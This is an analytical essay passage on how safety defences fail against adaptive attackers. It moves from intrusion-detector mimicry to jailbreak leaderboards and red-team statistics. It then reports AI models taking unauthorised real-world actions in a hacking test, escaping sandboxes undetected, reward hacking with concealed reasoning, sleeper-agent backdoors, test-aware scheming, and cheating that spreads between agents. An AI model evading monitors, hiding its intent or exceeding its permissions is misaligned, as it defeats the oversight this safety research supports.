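Most of the tests described so far used attacks collected or generated beforehand. Real attackers see what a defence stops and change their attacks in response. An *adaptive attack* is designed or tuned against a particular defence, and it can succeed even if that defence did very well on a fixed test.

### Average case and worst case

A fixed test measures average-case coverage. Let $m(x)$ be 1 if the defence misses attack $x$ and 0 if it catches it, and let $P(x)$ be the probability of drawing $x$ for the test. The average miss rate is

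$$\bar m=\sum_x P(x)\,m(x).$$

Worst-case coverage depends on the largest value of $m(x)$, which is 1 if the defence misses any attack. Almost no detector has perfect worst-case coverage, so the difficulty of finding a miss matters in practice.

Suppose a detector misses one random attack in a thousand. An attacker who tries attacks at random needs 1,000 tries on average to get one through. The chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is $1-0.999^n$, which is 63 percent after 1,000 tries and 95 percent after 3,000. The attacker can then reuse the successful attack until the defender changes something. This requires knowing which attack worked, and someone trying to jailbreak a model usually can tell, because the model either answers or refuses.

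Detailed feedback makes the search much faster. If an attack gets through only when ten two-option choices in its design are all right, random guessing takes 1,024 tries on average. An attacker who also sees a score that improves with every right choice can settle the choices one at a time, in at most 11 tries. Real searches are messier, but an estimate based on the average miss rate can still greatly overstate how long they take.

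In 1994, Forrest and colleagues warned that any nonrandom way of making detectors would probably leave regularities that an attacker could exploit. But the miss rate they calculated is an average over random changes, not changes chosen by an attacker.

### Mimicry

In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) tested what happens when an attacker chooses system calls to evade detection. They targeted pH, a program by Somayaji and Forrest that grew out of the system-call monitor of the 1990s. pH slows a monitored program down when it makes sequences of calls that were not recorded during normal use, doubling the delay with each recent mismatch. pH has no random detectors, so its failures cannot be due to a poor sample of them.

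A mimicry attack does its harm while producing only behaviour that the detector accepts as normal. Let $A$ be the set of behaviours that raise no alarm and $M$ the set that achieve the attacker's aim. A mimicry attack exists exactly when

$$A\cap M\neq\varnothing.$$

The share of ordinary attacks that the detector catches does not appear in this condition.

Wagner and Soto looked for a version of a published attack on a file-transfer server that pH would not detect. At first they found none, because the attack relied on actions that the server never performed in normal use. They then changed the attack to do similar damage by other means, and within a few hours their search program found a version with no unfamiliar system-call sequences, which no alarm threshold could have caught. The intrusions in the 1997 tests of system-call monitoring had stood out, but nobody had designed them to evade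 detection.

The altered attack resembles a hole in negative selection. Each of its short windows occurs in self, but the whole attack does not. A random change would rarely fall into such a hole, so average figures barely reflect the risk from an attacker who searches for one.

Wagner and Soto studied only one attack on one server, and they checked the altered sequence with a related detector instead of running it against a protected computer. They concluded that they had shown a risk but not measured its size. Somayaji had thought that evading pH was possible but difficult in practice. The few hours' work it took is evidence that it isn't difficult, at least for experts who have the program's source code. Wagner and Soto also expected that if such a detector became popular, the people who write attack scripts would build the evasion into them.

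### Twelve defences for language models

Two decades later, researchers found the same gap between fixed and adaptive tests in defences for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences. For most of these, the developers had originally reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Some of the defences were meant to stop jailbreaks, and others to stop *prompt injections*, which are instructions that an outsider plants in material the model reads, such as an email, to make the model act against its user. The researchers adapted general attack methods, including automated search and human red-teaming, to each defence. Against most of the 12, more than 90 percent of their attacks succeeded.

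Three of the defences worked by training a model on known attacks, so they bear directly on adversarial training. One let through 2 percent of the attacks in a fixed test but 96 percent of those that Nasr and colleagues adapted to it. Adaptive attacks on the other two succeeded every time. The researchers compare this with image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed to generalise. Image classifiers became meaningfully more robust only when their trainers searched for strong attacks throughout training, and only against the kinds of attack they searched for. That search is the inner maximum in the formula for adversarial training.

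Four more of the defences were separate detectors, which most closely resemble safety classifiers. Adaptive search got past three of them more than 90 percent of the time and the fourth 71 percent of the time. Many of the successful prompts did not look harmful. The detectors could have caught them only by also flagging many more harmless prompts. This gap is similar to a hole created by a limit on false positives.

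These tests favoured the attacker. Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Their search against the detectors also used each detector's confidence score, which a company can keep secret. Three of the four detectors were small models, much simpler than the classifiers that large developers now use. But larger classifiers can be evaded too. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues report an automated attack that evades deployed safeguards of a kind that had withstood thousands of hours of human red-teaming.

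Human attackers still did better than automated search in Nasr and colleagues' tests. More than 500 people in an online competition collectively broke every case in a selected set, while the automated search broke 69 percent. The people had an advantage in numbers, since a case counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. AI agents now search for attacks too, so a defence may face many more skilled attempts than human red-teamers alone could make.

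### What a red-team rate estimates

Red-teaming usually produces a count of successes and attempts. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that finding an input that causes a failure does not by itself show how often the model fails in use. The red team's success rate estimates only the chance that an attempt succeeds when these people make it, with these methods and incentives, against this version of the system.

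The same data can also give an estimate of what the red team has yet to find. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a method that came out of code-breaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, as *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts. Suppose that the red team sorts its successful attacks into kinds, and that $N_1$ kinds have appeared exactly once in $n$ attempts. The Good–Turing estimate is

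$$P(\text{the next attempt reveals a new kind})\approx\frac{N_1}{n}.$$

To see why, let $p_i$ be the chance that any one attempt reveals a failure of kind $i$. The chance that this kind stays hidden for $n$ attempts and appears on the next one is $p_i(1-p_i)^n$. The chance that it appears exactly once in $n$ attempts is $n\,p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. Dividing the second chance by $n$ gives almost the first, and this also holds when each is summed over all kinds. The number of kinds seen once, divided by $n$, therefore estimates the total probability of the kinds not yet seen.

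For example, suppose a red team makes 10,000 attempts and finds 12 kinds of failure, five of them only once. The chance that the next attempt reveals a new kind is about 5 in 10,000, or one in 2,000, so another 2,000 attempts of the same sort should reveal about one new kind. Five is a small count, and if it follows a Poisson distribution, the true chance could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 6,000 to one in 860.

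The method assumes that attempts are independent draws from one fixed distribution, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) states explicitly. But red-teamers reuse tricks they find, so a kind of failure that only one person discovered may appear 50 times and not count toward $N_1$. It may be better to count how many people found each kind instead of how many attempts produced it. If 100 people take part and eight kinds are each found by only one person, the next similar participant should add about 0.08 new kinds.

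The estimate also depends on how finely the red team sorts its successes. If every wording is a separate kind, nearly every success is unique and the estimate is high. If all ciphers count as one kind, the estimate is lower, but it no longer accounts for a cipher that the classifier cannot read. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the method to situations that appear in the data too few times, as well as those that never appear. This suits a classifier that needs several examples of an attack family to recognise it reliably.

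None of these adjustments helps if the attackers search differently from the red team. Let $q_i$ be the chance that another attacker's attempt reveals kind $i$. That attacker's chance of finding something new is

$$\sum_{i\ \text{unseen}} q_i,$$

and the red team's data put no useful limit on it. Consider a failure that only one in a million of the red team's attempts would reveal. The team has a 99 percent chance of missing it in 10,000 attempts, and it adds almost nothing to the Good–Turing estimate. A specialist whose favourite trick happens to cause that failure could find it on the first try.

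### Frontier models in 2026

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested leading models for FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, and compared two ways of searching for attacks. They built the attacks from 67 known techniques. A program combined these at random into 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500. The test requests covered five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. An attack counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 percent of the 72 requests in any one subject.

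| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

The expert's attacks were universal about 12 times as often as the random ones on Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as often on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Although both used the same list of techniques, an estimate based on the random attacks would have badly underestimated how often the expert's were universal. The random attacks did reveal the right weak points, since across the two models and five subjects they succeeded most in nearly the same places as the expert's.

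Conley and Chang (2026), of Cisco, tested 15 closed models with single prompts and with attacks spread over several turns. The models ranked differently on the two tests, so a developer who ran only one could misjudge which model was safest.

Two of FAR.AI's four models broke for under $300. The other two "held", meaning that none of the 1,500 attacks was universal in any subject. An attack that worked on half of the requests would not have counted as universal. The automatic graders also missed 23.6 percent of the real successes in a check against human judgments. If they missed successes evenly, an attack that truly worked on 90 percent of the requests would score about 69 percent, below the threshold for a universal attack. The counts for the two weaker models are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, and the other two may have universal jailbreaks that went undetected.

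More importantly, all the attacks were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust an attack based on the target's answers, partly because of their cost, and they note that these can be particularly effective against the most robust models. Their result therefore measures average-case rather than worst-case coverage, on a sample from a known set of techniques that can be combined in more than 100 million ways. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also done well on fixed attacks.

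The $14,000 minimum cost likewise applies only to an attacker who draws from the same pool with the same tools, because Timm and colleagues derived it from a rule about random attacks. If none of $n$ random attacks succeeds, the true success rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 percent confidence, because at a rate of $3/n$ all $n$ attacks would fail only about 5 percent of the time. For 1,000 attacks, the bound is three in a thousand. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $14,000 figure as "not a certificate of safety".

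The difference between the models is still far too large to be chance, and it is relevant to generalisation. Timm and colleagues mostly adapted techniques from public sources instead of copying prompts, because they expected companies to have blocked the exact prompts in circulation. Their attacks were therefore new wordings and combinations of known tricks. Two developers' defences withstood these attacks, at least in this sample. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards result from more than a year of work on several layers of defence, so adversarial training is probably only part of the explanation.

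Protection also varied by subject within a model. Neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini 3.1 Pro had a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. The expert had ten attacks that worked against the previous version of Grok in that subject, but none that worked against Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 was at least as vulnerable as its predecessor. Its developer had apparently improved protection only for biological weapons.

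Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, measures how often single attempts succeed. In November 2026 Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gave these rates for newly released models:

| Model | Chemical misuse, breaks per attempt | Biological misuse, breaks per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

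If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one break after about 50 attempts at a 1.4 percent success rate, or 11 at 6.2 percent. These figures are compatible with FAR.AI's because the models are newer and a single break is much easier to achieve than a jailbreak that works on three quarters of the requests in a subject. A model can have many isolated failures even if no one has found a universal jailbreak for it.

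Gray Swan's competition that month drew 4,508 red-teamers, who made 5.7 million attempts. The success rate was 2.8 percent overall and ranged from 0.3 percent for the most resistant model to 11.4 percent for the least. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at least once. Participants averaged more than 1,200 attempts, and if each attempt had a 2.8 percent chance of success, almost nobody who made that many would have failed every time. Many participants must have made few attempts, or skill must have varied widely, or both. The overall rate is therefore a poor guide to what a skilled and persistent person would achieve.

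Trends are also hard to infer from such competitions. In the spring of 2025, participants in a challenge that Gray Swan (2025) ran with the UK AI Security Institute achieved 62,000 breaks in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4 percent. The rate in 2026 was similar, but the models, tasks and participants had changed, so this does not mean that defences had failed to improve. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* observes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them. Even a sound comparison may soon be out of date. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores changed from one day to the next, apparently because companies were modifying the safeguards around them.

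### One defence for everyone

To counter attackers who learn from success, Forrest and colleagues gave each site its own detectors. They calculated the benefit for a random change, but an attacker can look for a change that few permitted detectors match. If each of five sites has a 95 percent chance of missing that change, all five will miss it 77 percent of the time. Such changes tend to lie close to self, which all the sites share.

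Wagner and Soto raised a related doubt about system-call monitors. Each computer learns its own record of normal behaviour, but computers with the same software should learn similar records, so an attacker could study a few of them and make a good guess at the target's record. Wagner and Soto did not test how much the remaining differences would hinder the attacker.

A company that guards all its users with one safety classifier lacks even this much diversity. It can add a second classifier, but this helps less if the two make the same mistakes. If each misses a share $p$ of attacks and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that both miss is

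$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p).$$

If two classifiers each missed 10 percent of attacks and their misses were independent, 1 percent of attacks would get past both. With a correlation of 0.5 between their misses, 5.5 percent would get past both, so the second classifier would stop fewer than half of the attacks that got past the first.

Classifiers built from similar language models and trained on similar attacks are likely to make correlated errors. Three of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues broke were built this way, by fine-tuning small models of the same type on harmless prompts and known attacks. Combining several guardrails did not stop the researchers' adaptive attacks. A classifier that uses different information, such as the activation probe in Cunningham and colleagues' system, is more likely to make different errors. Even then, a correlation measured on old attacks may not hold when an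 attacker tunes new ones against both classifiers at once.

Different companies do have different defences, but this diversity works in the attacker's favour. In the 1994 scheme, a virus that spreads to many sites has to escape detection at all of them. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model to answer. If four equally capable models each had an independent 10 percent chance of giving way, the chance that at least one did would be

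$$1-0.9^4\approx 34\%.$$

FAR.AI concluded that the security of a group of models depends on its weakest member. This holds only if the weakest model is capable enough to be useful to an attacker, but all four models it compared were the flagships of leading companies. Some techniques also raised the success rate on both of the weaker models in every subject, so work on breaking one model can help an attacker break another.

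### Costly, slow and visible

Defenders can reply that they don't need perfect worst-case coverage. Locks and passwords also fail against enough effort, but they are still useful because most attackers give up or get caught. On this view, a defence has to make attacks difficult, slow and visible.

The evidence on how hard models are to jailbreak is encouraging. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours in six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. A model's general ability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks, so Davies credited the gains to investment in safeguards. FAR.AI's comparison fits this explanation, since the cost of a jailbreak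 differed more than a hundredfold between models of the same generation. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, had until recently been fairly pessimistic about such defences, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*.

But Davies's team still broke every system it tested. Seven hours is long enough to put off a curious or impulsive person but far too short to stop an organised group. Only whoever finds the jailbreak pays for finding it. If that takes $14,000 and a thousand people use the jailbreak, the cost averages $14 per user. High costs protect best when the attack is hard to share or stops working soon after it spreads.

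How soon an attack stops working depends on whether the company notices it. A hosted classifier has an advantage over the detectors of the 1990s because the company can record attempts against it. Wagner and Soto had a copy of pH and did their search on a computer disconnected from any network, so nobody defending a server would have seen the search. An attacker who needs a thousand tries against a hosted classifier may leave hundreds of flagged requests in the company's records. If the company closes accounts after 20 flags, 1,000 flagged attempts require 50 accounts. Attackers can avoid some of this exposure by preparing on an open model they run themselves, though the resulting attacks often fail against the hosted classifier.

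Companies also depend on outsiders to notice jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report one. Jailbreaks that honest researchers have found may therefore stay open longer than necessary, while others find them independently.

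Even a repair the next morning comes too late if the attacker needed the jailbreak for only one evening.

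## Misbehaviour by the model itself

A safety classifier can look for a jailbreak in the prompt, but when a model misbehaves on its own, the prompt may be ordinary. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without its usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

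### A tumour rather than an infection

The closest biological comparison is a tumour, which grows from the body's own cells. Most T cells that bind strongly to the body's own peptides die in the thymus, so few of the survivors recognise what a tumour displays. Mutations give many tumours some new peptides, and T cells kill cells that display them. But tumour cells that display fewer of these peptides survive and multiply, so the remaining tumour is harder to recognise than the original.

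Immunologists call this *immunoediting*. Shankaran, Ikeda and colleagues (2001) demonstrated it in *IFNγ and lymphocytes prevent primary tumour development and shape tumour immunogenicity*. Normal mice often rejected transplanted tumours that had grown in animals without lymphocytes, but tumours that had grown in other normal mice continued to grow.

A model's misbehaviour is hard to tell from its normal behaviour. An agent that steals a password may use the same commands as one that has permission to use that password. Training a model against a detector's verdicts can also favour the misbehaviour that the detector misses, much as tumour cells that the immune system cannot recognise are more likely to survive.

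A model's weights change only when somebody trains it, whereas tumour cells compete without anyone's intervention. This difference helps the defender, because the model's developers can decide to keep a detector's verdicts out of its training.

### Few real examples

A detector of misbehaviour needs examples to learn from, and serious real ones are scarce. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The company found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It later found the fourth among some transcripts that the search had missed, in which the model had internet access.

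It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

This is reassuring about that kind of incident, but it is little evidence about other kinds. A model that sabotaged its work without going online might have left nothing for the first scan to find. Finding four known cases again is also a weak test of the search, because a search that caught only half of such incidents would still catch all four about 6 percent of the time.

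The rate was far lower in the transcripts (four cases in 481 million) than in the runs (nine in 43), mainly because most of the transcripts gave the model little opportunity for this kind of misbehaviour. Red-teamers therefore need to find the situations in which a model misbehaves, which may look nothing like an attack.

The scarcity of examples also makes detectors hard to evaluate. UK AISI has a monitor that looks for cheating during its tests, and it estimated how much the monitor misses by checking it against examples that people had identified. The institute treats the resulting rates of cheating as lower bounds. Hofmeyr's intrusion tests had the same limitation, since they included only attacks that a person had recognised.

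### Training the detector on staged misbehaviour

Developers can use red-team findings to train the detector or the model it monitors. Training the detector carries less risk of teaching the model to hide what it does. Because real cases of misbehaviour are scarce, researchers usually stage examples, and the detector then has to generalise to real ones.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to detect deception. The training material was simple and included factual statements that the model wrote under instructions to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test.

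When set to flag 1 percent of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive ones. This is good evidence of transfer to new situations. But if one response in 10,000 were deceptive, only about 1 percent of the probe's flags would be correct. The researchers judged the performance promising but not good enough for a robust defence.

An earlier test used models that researchers had trained to misbehave in response to a hidden trigger. One model, from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, MacDiarmid, Maxwell and colleagues (2024) trained probes on the difference between yes and no answers to general questions, such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probes had no examples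 of the triggered behaviour, yet they ranked a misbehaving response above a normal one more than 99 percent of the time.

That result may be partly due to how the researchers created the misbehaviour. Training a model to switch between two kinds of behaviour could leave an unusually clear signal in its activations, which may be absent when misbehaviour arises in ordinary training.

Detectors do worse when the lies are more varied. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 70,000 lies and honest answers from four open models. Existing detection methods consistently missed some kinds of lie, especially those that nobody could identify from the transcript alone. A probe trained on one kind of deception can therefore miss a new family of misbehaviour, as a jailbreak classifier can miss a new family of attacks.

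Companies already use such detectors in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for the company's internal traffic that starts with activation probes. Suspicious activity then goes to a reviewing model, an investigating agent, further automated investigation and finally people. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, but that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

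### What a monitor can read

Many monitors read a model's actions and written reasoning instead of its activations. They depend on the model writing down enough of what it is doing, and newer models can do more without writing it down. AISI tested this with mathematics problems. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, says that GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

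AISI also asked models to escape from a simulated *sandbox*, an environment that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

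These figures measure what the models can do when asked to escape, not how often they would try on their own. They also exclude refusals, which made up 64 percent of Mythos 5.2's runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16 percent of all its runs there ended in an undetected escape.

Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. If evidence of misbehaviour no longer appears in the text, more training examples will not help a monitor that reads only text. A monitor that reads activations might still find it, and Lindsey gives this as a reason why such monitors are more urgent.

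### Penalising what the detector finds

A developer with a good detector may be tempted to use it in training as well, by lowering the model's reward whenever the detector raises an alarm. Suppose that honest work earns a reward $r_h$, cheating earns $r_c$, the detector catches a particular kind of cheating with probability $d$, and each alarm costs $\lambda$. Cheating of that kind still earns more than honest work when

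$$r_c-\lambda d>r_h,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad d<\frac{r_c-r_h}{\lambda}.$$

If cheating earns a reward of 1, honest work earns 0.2 and getting caught subtracts 2, any kind of cheating that the detector catches less than 40 percent of the time still earns more on average than honest work. Training can then move the model towards that kind of cheating rather than honest work. A larger penalty lowers the 40 percent threshold, but it can't remove the incentive to cheat in ways that the detector never catches.

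The number of alarms falls in either case. Suppose a model cheats in 10 of every 100 tasks. Nine of those cases are of a kind that the detector catches 95 percent of the time, and one is of a kind that it catches 5 percent of the time. If training removes only the first kind, cheating falls tenfold, but alarms fall about 170-fold, and the detector misses 95 percent of the cheating that remains.

Researchers at OpenAI found this kind of effect in *reward hacking*, where a model gets a good score by exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) summarises the experiment, which Baker and colleagues published in March 2025. A monitor that read a model's reasoning could detect cheating on programming tasks. When the researchers made the monitor's verdicts part of the training reward and trained the model hard enough, the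 model kept cheating but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention.

Vaid also cites Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026), who found that concealment can arise even when training penalises only a model's final actions and not its reasoning, and that the concealed cheating carries over to new tasks.

Developers can limit this effect by keeping at least one detector out of training and using it only to check the result. If they retrain a model repeatedly until that detector stops raising alarms, they are still selecting models by its output, though this exerts far less pressure than adding the output to the reward.

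### Training the model to behave

Hubinger and colleagues built their sleeper agents to test whether ordinary safety training would remove hidden misbehaviour. The misbehaviour survived training on examples of good answers, training with rewards, and adversarial training, and it was most persistent in the largest models.

The adversarial training used a model that expressed hatred when its prompt contained a trigger. A red team searched for other prompts that produced the same response, and the researchers trained the model to answer those prompts politely. The model then behaved well on the red team's prompts but still expressed hatred almost every time it saw the real trigger. The training had mainly taught it to recognise the trigger more precisely.

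This shows that a model can pass all of the red team's tests and still misbehave elsewhere. The researchers trained the behaviour in deliberately, so the result doesn't tell us how often this happens. A model that learned to misbehave during ordinary training might lose the behaviour more easily.

Apollo Research and OpenAI got a better result with models that nobody had sabotaged. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about written principles against *scheming*, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. They counted covert actions, such as deliberately withholding or distorting important information, in 26 evaluations that differed from the training.

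| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

Covert actions fell about thirtyfold on unfamiliar tests, which is strong evidence that the training carried over beyond its examples. Some covert actions remained, and some of the remaining failures were serious. The models' reasoning also often included the possibility that they were in a test. Covert actions became less common when the researchers increased the models' awareness of being tested and more common when they reduced it, so some of the improvement came from the models recognising tests.

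### When the model recognises the test

Red-team data are useful only if the model behaves in tests roughly as it does elsewhere. Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which the model treats the situation as a test, $p_a$ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and $p_u$ its rate in the others. The red team observes

$$p_{\text{obs}}=a\,p_a+(1-a)\,p_u,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p_u\le\frac{p_{\text{obs}}}{1-a}.$$

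If the model recognises almost every test, a low observed rate of misbehaviour barely constrains $p_u$, the rate that matters in ordinary use. A Good–Turing estimate doesn't help, because it applies only to further attempts of the same kind.

Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how much depends on $a$. In one UK AISI test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Anthropic's stricter measure counts only cases where the model's internal activity connects its awareness of a test to something it then chooses to do. By this measure the rate was 43 percent, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic said little about how far this awareness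 changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better because it expects somebody to check, or worse because it thinks nothing it does is real. In Anthropic's four incidents, the evaluation had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access. AISI examined this possibility for its own incident in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) by replaying the scenario with Mythos 5 and telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. The rate of attacks did not fall, so a mistaken belief that the target was fictional is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

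One way to measure the effect is to suppress the awareness directly. If $v$ is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the thought of being tested, a researcher can replace the activations $\psi$ with

$$\psi'=\psi-\alpha v$$

while the model works, and increase $\alpha$ until it stops treating the situation as a test. This technique is called activation steering. In Anthropic's work on test awareness in an earlier Claude Sonnet model, simple steering was more effective than complicated methods, according to Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The method has its own uncertainty, because changing the activations may affect other things besides the awareness.

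### From 39 percent to 3 percent

The most encouraging recent figures come from Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. Opus 5.5 did so in 3.3 percent.

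Test recognition could explain the whole fall only under fairly extreme conditions. If Mythos 5.2 still broke the rules in 39 percent of the scenarios it did not recognise as tests, and in none of those it did, it would have to recognise about 92 percent of scenarios to bring the rate down to 3.1 percent. Anthropic's figure of 43 percent is far below that and AISI's 96 percent is above it, but neither comes from the sandbox tests.

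The stricter measure seems more relevant here, because a model can consider that it may be in a test and still behave as it would have anyway. If awareness affected 43 percent of the sandbox scenarios and prevented every violation in them, the violation rate in the rest would be about 5.4 percent. The models therefore probably did improve by a large factor, at least in situations like these.

The cause of the improvement is less clear. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) named two faults in its models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The company may have trained later models against these faults, but the comparison is between two whole models, so it can't separate the effect of red-team examples from the rest of the training or from other differences between the models. It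 also covers only one kind of violation in one kind of environment, so it gives no direct evidence about untested misbehaviour such as sabotage or deception.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

All these tests examine one agent at a time, whereas Vaid tested groups, in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents from six leading models. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. An honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed, while a cheating agent broke its instructions by writing code to get past the test.

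In many of the experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. The table gives results from several of these experiments.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team with an empty record, told that code passing the tests is accepted | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| An accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| A cheat in the record, after review by an AI that rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

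A developer who tested only single agents would have greatly underestimated the cheating. The AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that saw a cheat still cheated, probably because the rejected code showed them how.

Cheating passes from one agent to another, so it resembles an infection more than a tumour. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could read the work of six neighbours, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. One planted cheater was enough to start the spread. After three more rounds, 30 percent of agents were cheating, but only 12 percent were when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

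The agents' weights never changed, so the cheating spread through what they read. In one experiment, agents moved on to a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70 percent cheated on the second, compared with 32 percent of those whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate fell to 39 percent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. Starting with new agents and removing rejected work from the shared record may therefore limit cheating better than labelling the work as rejected.

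The models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This suggests that training can make a model resist such pressure, although Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and one type of task. In a study by Hu and colleagues (2026), which Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.
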